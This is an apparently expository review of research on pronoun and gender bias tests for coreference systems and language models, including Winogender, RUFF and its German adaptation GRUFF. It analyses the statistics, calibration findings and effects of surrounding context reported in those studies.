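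| Nominative: base and large | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Accusative: base and large | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Possessive: base and large | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The overlaps between cases range from 0.00 to 0.29. Some biases contradict each other. For example, SpanBERT-base has a positive bias between "manager" and "them" but a negative one between "manager" and "their". The two versions of SpanBERT also differ, although they were trained on the same data. The base version has a positive bias between "she" and "machinist", while the large version has one between "she" and "hairdresser".

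These numbers are hard to judge because Gautam and colleagues do not report what chance would produce. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two sets contains 12 of the 60 occupations, drawn at random. On average they share 12 × 12 / 60 = 2.4 occupations. Together they contain 24 − 2.4 = 21.6 different ones, so the overlap is about 2.4 / 21.6 = 0.11. In roughly 90% of such draws, the sets share one to four occupations, and the overlap is between 0.04 and 0.20.

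The paper charts the bias rates but doesn't give the number of occupations in each set. An overlap of 0.06 requires at least 16 different occupations, one of them shared, so the sizes of the two sets must add up to at least 17. Twelve is therefore a plausible size for a set, though the real sizes surely vary. The overlap expected by chance would be about 0.05 with sets of 6 and 0.20 with sets of 20. These figures would be somewhat lower if an occupation counted as shared only when its bias had the same direction in both sets.

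The 24 overlaps between cases average 0.09, close to the 0.11 in the illustration. The sets for "she" and "her" therefore look almost as unrelated as random ones. The clearest exception is the comparison of nominative and possessive forms in SpanBERT-large, where all four overlaps are above 0.11. The overlaps between the two model sizes average 0.19, partly because both versions under-link "they" and "xe" to many occupations, and large sets overlap more by chance. For "he" and "she" alone, the average is 0.14.

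### Real differences or noise

Unrelated sets can arise because each form has its own real and stable biases, as Gautam and colleagues believe, or because the test measures the biases too unreliably for the sets to match. The second explanation is plausible because each occupation has only one pair of templates per case, so a single different answer can move an occupation into or out of a set.

An answer about one pronoun can change the results for others. If a system solves a pair only with "xe", its failures with "he", "she" and "they" may all count as biases. If it instead gets one of the two "xe" sentences wrong, the pair is excluded and none of those failures count as biases, although its answers for "he", "she" and "they" are the same.

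The word "her" provides a partial check because it is both accusative and possessive. Gautam and colleagues use "grammatical case" to mean the pronoun's surface form, which is identical for both uses of "her". Yet the overlap between the two cases was 0.00 in SpanBERT-large and 0.13 in SpanBERT-base. Spelling can't explain this low overlap. It could come from the pronoun's role in the sentence, the different situations the templates describe, or chance.

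A direct test of whether grammatical case matters would need at least two pairs of templates in the same case for each occupation. If the biases from two "she" pairs overlapped much more than those from a "she" pair and a "her" pair, case would matter. If both overlaps were about 0.1, the unreliability of single pairs would be enough to explain the published results. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their single set of templates gives only "a point in the distribution of bias" for each occupation.

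*The MultiBERTs* (2021) shows that results on the original Winogender sentences can vary widely between almost identical models. It covers 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ only in random choices made during training. The researchers built coreference systems on each copy and correlated the occupation scores with the labour statistics. Accuracy hardly varied, at about 62.6%, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, so a study of just one copy could have found almost no relation to the labour market or a strong one.

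This makes it risky to attribute the difference between SpanBERT-base and SpanBERT-large to their size, since Gautam and colleagues had only one copy of each. The variation may not all be measurement error, because much of it came from the training of BERT itself, and the copies may have learned different associations. But *PolyPythias* (2025), which examines fifty training runs of another family of language models, attributes the large variance of its own gender-bias measures to poor reliability, for example because the tests are small, rather than to actual differences in bias.

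Averages are more dependable than results for single occupations or models. Across the 25 copies in *The MultiBERTs*, the correlation with the labour statistics averaged 0.42. It fell to 0.26 after the researchers trained the copies further on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she", a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Training new models on such text from the start gave 0.19, but this further drop could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The evidence for it looked strong (p = 0.005) only when the researchers treated the 60 occupations as fixed, which ignores that other occupations might have given a different result.

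If noise explains the low overlaps, the finding about "she" and "her" is much weaker, and so are many conclusions that researchers draw from a few templates. A single pair can't establish that SpanBERT-base treats "them" and "their" differently for managers. The Winogender score for one occupation is no more reliable, since it rests on two templates and close copies of them. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) found that harmless-looking changes to the Winogender sentences, such as paraphrases, altered both the measured bias and the ranking of models.

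### Whether the results make pronouns a poor proxy

In the thesis, Gautam concludes more broadly that pronouns are a "noisy stand-in for gender" and "inconsistent proxies" for social gender across grammatical cases. The reasoning appears to be that if "she" and "her" both stood for women, a system biased about women would show the same bias with both words.

The conclusion is too broad if it is about people's gender. Anyone who goes by "she" ordinarily also goes by "her", so the two forms are equally good or bad evidence of a person's gender. A difference in how SpanBERT treats them can't come from a difference between the people they refer to. Better evidence on this question comes from people who go by several pronoun sets or whose pronouns don't match their gender.

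The results bear on whether pronouns are a good way to detect a system's stereotypes. If a system shows a bias about plumbers with "she" but not with "her", a researcher who tests only "she" may report a stereotype that does not appear with "her". This is a good reason to test all the forms, but it applies to any unreliable measurement and would remain true even if every pronoun matched a person's gender perfectly. The difference between forms also does not show that stereotypes about women have no influence on the answers, because a real influence can be hard to see in one pair of sentences.

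Gautam and colleagues make recommendations that don't depend on the stronger claim. They ask researchers to investigate why accusative pronouns are harder, to include more pronouns, and to stop treating bias as an opposition between two pronouns. They also recommend checking test data carefully, automatically where possible, and testing on realistic text as well as constructed sentences. The differences in accuracy between cases, measured on 480 sentences per case, are a much stronger reason to pay attention to grammatical case than the overlaps are.

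### Results without a link to the workforce

The new method works with any set of pronouns that fits the templates, so a researcher can add another neopronoun without deciding which gender it stands for or finding employment figures for the people who use it. A result such as "SpanBERT-large under-links 'she' to 'plumber' in this pair" describes only how the model handles the word "she".

Such a claim doesn't explain why the bias matters. People worry about "she" and "surgeon" because women have long had difficulty entering and advancing in surgery, and a program that fails to link the two words could add to it. The method counts a negative bias between "xem" and "cashier" as the same kind of result, though the cause may only be that "xem" is rare. A count of biases therefore doesn't distinguish those that follow a social pattern from accidents of training.

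Gautam and colleagues rely on such a pattern when they say that the biases against "he", "him" and "his" for secretaries match social stereotypes. They cite a US study of gender stereotypes for this, but don't compare the full sets of biased occupations with it. Checking whether the system under-links "she" where people expect men would restore the connection with women and men at work, even without labour statistics. The researcher would also have to defend the assumption that "she" brings women to mind.

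## What the schemas measure when applied to language models

A coreference system receives a sentence containing a pronoun and decides who the pronoun refers to. Researchers who test language models often remove the pronoun instead and ask the model to fill the gap. In the Winogender sentence "The nurse notified the patient that her shift would be ending," the only correct answer for a coreference system is that "her" refers to the nurse. But if "her" is removed, nothing in the sentence shows whether the nurse goes by "she", "he", "they" or "xe", so the possessive form of any of these would be correct.

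In the original test, a program that resolves the two sentences of a minimal pair differently has made at least one mistake. When a language model chooses the pronoun, no single choice is a mistake. To call its choices biased, a researcher must first decide how often each pronoun should occur.

The change was gradual. In 2019 *SuperGLUE* still gave systems the pronoun and tested whether they found the right person. Predicting a missing pronoun suits language models better, since they work by estimating which words are likely. By 2023 Anthropic was using the Winogender templates for pronoun prediction, in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024), Gautam, Bingert and colleagues call pronoun prediction without context a popular way to measure bias, citing a 2019 study by Kurita and colleagues among others.

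### What an unbiased score would be

Anthropic's researchers correlated a model's probability of using a female pronoun for each occupation with the labour statistics. They interpret a correlation of 1 as a perfect reflection of real employment. They write that a correlation near 0 can occur if the model mostly uses neutral pronouns or uses "he" and "she" equally often.

The correlation doesn't separate these cases reliably. Suppose a model writes "they" 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% between "she" and "he" in proportion to the numbers of women and men in each occupation. Its correlation is exactly 1, although it rarely attributes a gender to anyone.

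The ideal could be at least three things: equal use of "he" and "she", a match with the labour statistics, or "they" whenever the text gives no information. To see how much these differ, suppose an occupation is 90% women and 10% men, all the women go by "she", all the men go by "he", and nobody minds "they" from a writer who doesn't know them. The table shows how often each way of choosing a pronoun would be wrong about a randomly chosen worker.

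| Choice of pronoun | Wrong pronoun |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally often | 50% |
| "She" 90% of the time, "he" 10% | 18% |
| Always "she" | 10% |
| Always "they" | 0% |

A model that matches the workforce uses the wrong pronoun 18% of the time, because it calls 10% of the women "he" and 90% of the men "she". A model that always wrote "she" would make fewer mistakes, so accuracy about individuals can't be the reason to match the statistics. A better reason is that the nurses or plumbers in many generated stories would then resemble the American workforce. Someone who wants this must equate "she" with women and "he" with men, and accept that the stories will reproduce whatever imbalance the workforce has. One of Anthropic's prompts asked for this match directly. It gave the model a percentage for female pronouns and assigned the rest to male ones, which left nothing for "they".

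A target of equal pronoun use requires no employment figures. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, adopt this target and expect a perfectly unbiased model to choose each pronoun half the time. They allow only "he" and "she", because "they" fits a mechanic of any gender and so conveys less. They consider "she" appropriate only if the mechanic identifies as a woman. The target therefore assumes a one-to-one link between pronouns and gender identity, which people with several pronoun sets disprove. The test also measures which pronoun a model chooses when forced to pick between two. This may differ from its usual behaviour, since most models in Shan and colleagues' study often wrote "they".

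Under the third target, any guess about gender is unfair. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) counts an answer to a Winogender question as fair if it starts with "they", "their" or "them". This assumes that "they" attributes no gender and offends no one, which is reasonable when the person is a stranger. But one of the study's instructions is to answer with "they", and a high score after that instruction shows only that the model followed it.

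The target also makes ordinary sentences look prejudiced. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) lists "The technician told the customer that he had completed the repair" as a biased statement, but the writer may be describing a particular male technician. Only a pattern across many sentences, such as "he" for every technician and "she" for every nurse, is evidence of a stereotype.

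When the text gives no information about a person, "they" seems the best choice because it is least likely to be wrong. If the experimenter forbids "they", equal use of "he" and "she" is a sensible reference point. Either way, the score depends on a decision about how to write, which the Winogender sentences don't determine.

### Confidence and stereotypes

*The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) uses the sentences to study calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, one groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 80% confident in all its answers and 60% are correct,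 the error is 0.2.

A missing pronoun has no correct answer, so Sabir and colleagues defined one using human annotators, who judged whether the version with the male or the female pronoun was more stereotypical. A model's choice counts as correct if it matches their judgment. The table gives the calibration errors separately for sentences in which a model preferred a masculine pronoun and those in which it preferred a feminine one. The last column gives how often the model's choice matched the annotators' judgment on Winogender.

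| Model | Winogender, "he" | Winogender, "she" | WinoBias, "he" | WinoBias, "she" | Matches stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.066 | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.179 | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.249 | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.372 | 0.421 | 0.438 | 0.156 | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.139 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.121 | 65.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.079 | 0.273 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 69.6% |
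| DeepSeek-8B | 0.129 | 0.141 | 0.255 | 0.182 | 67.9% |

Five of the six models were worse calibrated on Winogender when they chose "she", but only two were on WinoBias. The table therefore gives little support to a general claim that models are less reliable about women.

Sabir and colleagues find a more consistent difference when they divide the WinoBias sentences by the annotators' label instead. All six models then have a larger error where the stereotype is female. For Gemma-2-9B, the error is 0.895 for these sentences and 0.067 where the stereotype is male. A strong overall preference for "he" would produce this result, because a model that confidently chooses "he" for everyone is nearly always "correct" where the stereotype is male and "wrong" where it is female. Gemma's choices matched the WinoBias stereotypes only 50.9% of the time, so it seems to favour "he" almost regardless of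 occupation.

Low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model is fair. A model that always chose the stereotypical pronoun with complete confidence would have an error of zero. So would a model that gave "he" and "she" 50% each, if half of its choices matched the annotators' labels. Sabir and colleagues nevertheless call GPT-J-6B and Falcon3-7B the "fairest" models on WinoBias because of their low and balanced errors. When they applied a standard correction to the models' probabilities, calibration error on WinoBias fell to about a third, but agreement with the stereotypes rose, from 61.1% to 76.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. They acknowledge that such a correction doesn't reduce bias.

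Another problem with the Winogender results is that Sabir and colleagues calculate the probability of a pronoun only from the words before it. The two paramedic templates are identical up to the pronoun, so a model must give the same probabilities in both, and these combine its gender associations for paramedics with those for passengers. GenderLex, another data set in the study, avoids this by putting the pronoun at the end of the sentence. Gemma-2-9B was the worst calibrated on GenderLex too, so its poor result doesn't depend on the position of the pronoun.

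### Answers that change with the surrounding text

If a model's stereotype about mechanics is a stable property, an unrelated sentence before the test sentence shouldn't change it much. Kumar and colleagues tested this with the 360 WinoPron templates and five downloadable models, the largest of which is gpt-oss-20b. Each model chose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun at least 200 times per template and condition. The masculine option came first in half of the prompts.

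In the main condition, the test sentence follows another sentence about the same two people. One example begins "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair", where "she" is the technician. The model then has to choose the customer's pronoun in a sentence where the technician says the customer "could pay in cash". The technician's pronoun is no evidence of the customer's. In a control condition, the test sentence follows an unrelated remark such as "The sky is blue" instead.

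Kumar and colleagues compared the models' choices with ratings of how strongly people associate each role with women. Employment figures would not have worked for half of the roles, such as customer, because they are not jobs. When the models were given only the test sentence, the choices of four of the five correlated significantly with the ratings. When a sentence with a pronoun for the other person came first, the correlations weakened and mostly disappeared. Only Llama 3.1 8B kept a significant correlation, and only after a masculine pronoun. All five models tended to repeat the gender of the preceding pronoun. Unrelated remarks generally had less effect.

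The finding makes it harder to predict a model's behaviour in longer texts from single sentences. It doesn't show that the stereotypes have gone, because a strong tendency to repeat a pronoun can hide a weaker preference. It is also unclear whether the models treated the first pronoun as evidence about a different person. When Kumar and colleagues asked whom the gap referred to, the models were right only 45% to 74% of the time, and guessing between the two people would give 50%. If a model wrongly links the gap to the technician, writing "she" again is reasonable. Some of the apparent failure in judging gender may therefore be a failure of coreference, the ability that the schemas originally tested.

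Kumar and colleagues also argue that simple repetition can't explain everything. They borrow a test of "contextuality", a concept from quantum theory. Let *X* and *Y* be the pronouns for the two people, with "she" counted as 1 and "he" as −1, and let E₁ and E₂ be averages for the two possible orders of the sentences. The test calculates

Δ = |E₁(*XY*) − E₂(*XY*)| − |E₁(*X*) − E₂(*X*)| − |E₁(*Y*) − E₂(*Y*)|.

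The product *XY* is 1 if the two pronouns match and −1 if they differ. If a model always repeats the first pronoun, *XY* averages 1 in both orders, so Δ can't be positive. If a model repeats the pronoun in one order and switches it in the other, and "he" and "she" are equally common overall, the averages are 1 and −1, and Δ is 2. Kumar and colleagues count a pair of templates as contextual if Δ is above zero. The share of contextual pairs they report ranges from 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 52% for Phi-4.

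The paper concludes that in these cases a model has no fixed bias that context merely shifts. A plainer description is that the effect of the first pronoun depends on which sentence comes first. The percentages also need checking, because the formula in the paper's appendix calculates the average of *XY* by multiplying the separate averages of *X* and *Y*, which can never give a positive Δ. The published figures must come from a different calculation.

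### Rewording and familiar sentences

Even without extra context, details of the wording affect the results, as Selvam and colleagues showed by paraphrasing the Winogender sentences. Kumar and colleagues cite similar findings from 2022 by Seshadri and colleagues. In Kumar and colleagues' own experiment, the order in which the prompt listed the two pronouns generally predicted a model's answer better than the stereotype did. A researcher who always wrote "he or she" in the prompt could mistake a preference for the first or last option for a gender bias. Alternating the order, as Kumar and colleagues did, solves this problem. Averaging over many paraphrases would help with the wording, but hardly any study of the schemas has covered all the reasonable ones.

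The Winogender sentences have also been public since 2018, so many current models were probably trained on them. A model that has memorised the intended answers could identify the right person without understanding the sentence, which would make it look more capable and less biased than it is. Memorisation is less obviously helpful when the model has to supply the pronoun. The published collection contains every sentence with "he", "she" and "they", so memorising it might push a model towards using all three equally. The model would then look fair on the test but might not treat the pronouns equally in new sentences.

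### Pronoun fidelity

A different kind of test avoids the question of the right target by giving the model the pronoun first. Gautam and colleagues call this task pronoun fidelity and built a data set for it, RUFF. In one example, an accountant has eaten a big meal, so "her stomach was full". Later the text leaves a gap before the accountant's "charges for preparing tax returns". The correct word is "her", regardless of the accountant's gender or what people expect of accountants.

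RUFF combines the 60 Winogender occupations with three grammatical cases and four pronoun sets ("he", "she", "they" and "xe"). Each combination has ten possible introductions, which gives 7,200 short texts, each with a missing pronoun to fill in. Adding up to five sentences about a second person with different pronouns between the introduction and the gap brings the total to over five million. In one such sentence, a taxpayer needs coffee because "their day had started very early". Two people who each filled in 600 of the gaps were right 99.8% of the time.

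The study covered 37 models, including BERT, RoBERTa, OPT, Pythia and Llama 2, all of which are now old. When the text mentioned only one person, every model scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four pronouns, and the best reached 95%. Accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she", and lower still for "they" and "xe". Adding one sentence about someone else reduced accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five such sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right only 37% of the time, while MosaicBERT, a far smaller model that reads the words on both sides of a gap, was right 87% of the time.

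The mistakes can reveal a stereotype without any employment figures. Gautam and colleagues first recorded which pronoun each model used for the accountant when the text gave none. If a model that used "his" then writes "his" again after reading "her stomach", it has reverted to its default pronoun. If it writes "their", it has copied the taxpayer's pronoun. These two errors made up 74% to 93% of the mistakes the researchers could classify, and copying was the more common one for most models.

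RUFF still treats each person as having a single pronoun set. This isn't a problem for its invented accountants, because the text gives each of them only one. A program could also score 100% by copying the first pronoun in the text, which is always the right one. A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one, much as with the original schemas.

### Attempts to explain the errors

Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, tested whether models that reason in steps do better. The study compared six models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further, mainly on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic. Over six data sets, including RUFF and WinoPron, accuracy rose by 31% relative to the original models. On the harder data sets, most of the models were still only slightly better than chance,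 and the only original model already trained to follow instructions got worse on RUFF items that don't mention a second person. Part of the improvement came from following instructions better. Some of the written reasoning was also explicitly based on stereotypes about names and occupations.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked inside ten models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. They copied parts of a model's internal state from one text to another and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed. They found traces of three processes: retrieving the pronoun that the text gave the person, repeating the latest pronoun, and using the stereotype for the person's occupation.

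A simple formula that combined all three processes predicted the models' choices closely, with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out the retrieval of the given pronoun made little difference, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on repetition and stereotypes. The high similarity is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a formula with only the retrieval process still reached 0.864 to 0.980 in nine of the ten models. Leaving out the other two processes made a very large difference only in Qwen2.5-7B, where the similarity fell from 0.915 to 0.700.

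### The German version

German nouns for people usually show gender, so a model has a second clue. A male vet is *der Tierarzt* and a female vet *die Tierärztin*. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) adapted RUFF to German, keeping its 60 occupations and using four grammatical cases and four pronoun sets: *er* ("he"), *sie* ("she") and the neopronouns *xier* and *en*. They also used two gender-neutral systems for nouns and articles, with forms such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*. They tested seven models on random samples of the data set, which has over seven million texts.

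The models almost always chose correctly between *er* and *sie* without any introduction, because the noun showed which was right. They almost never chose a neopronoun after a gender-neutral noun unless the text had already used one. Sentences about a second person again caused many errors. In most of these, the models copied that person's pronoun, even though the noun beside the gap still showed whether *er* or *sie* was right.

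| Pronoun set | Average accuracy, with 0 to 5 sentences about another person |
|---|---|
| *er* | 66.5% |
| *sie* | 63.2% |
| *xier* | 66.7% |
| *en* | 23.5% |

Mewes and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between *er*, *sie* and *xier*. They suggest that gendered nouns prevent the gap between "he" and "she" that appeared in English. This is plausible, but accuracy varied so much that a modest gap could have gone unnoticed, and the English study used mostly different models. Gendered nouns also change what the test measures, because a model that writes *sie* for *die Tierärztin* may be following the noun's grammatical gender instead of remembering the pronoun. This can't happen with "the vet" in English.

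The RUFF and GRUFF experiments and the studies of calibration and context did not include the leading models of 2026. The newest model in any of them appears to be gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025. Current models probably make far fewer errors than those in the RUFF study, judging by how well GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet reused "they" and "xe" in a task by Tang and colleagues. But that task didn't include a second person with different pronouns, and the older models failed when there was one.
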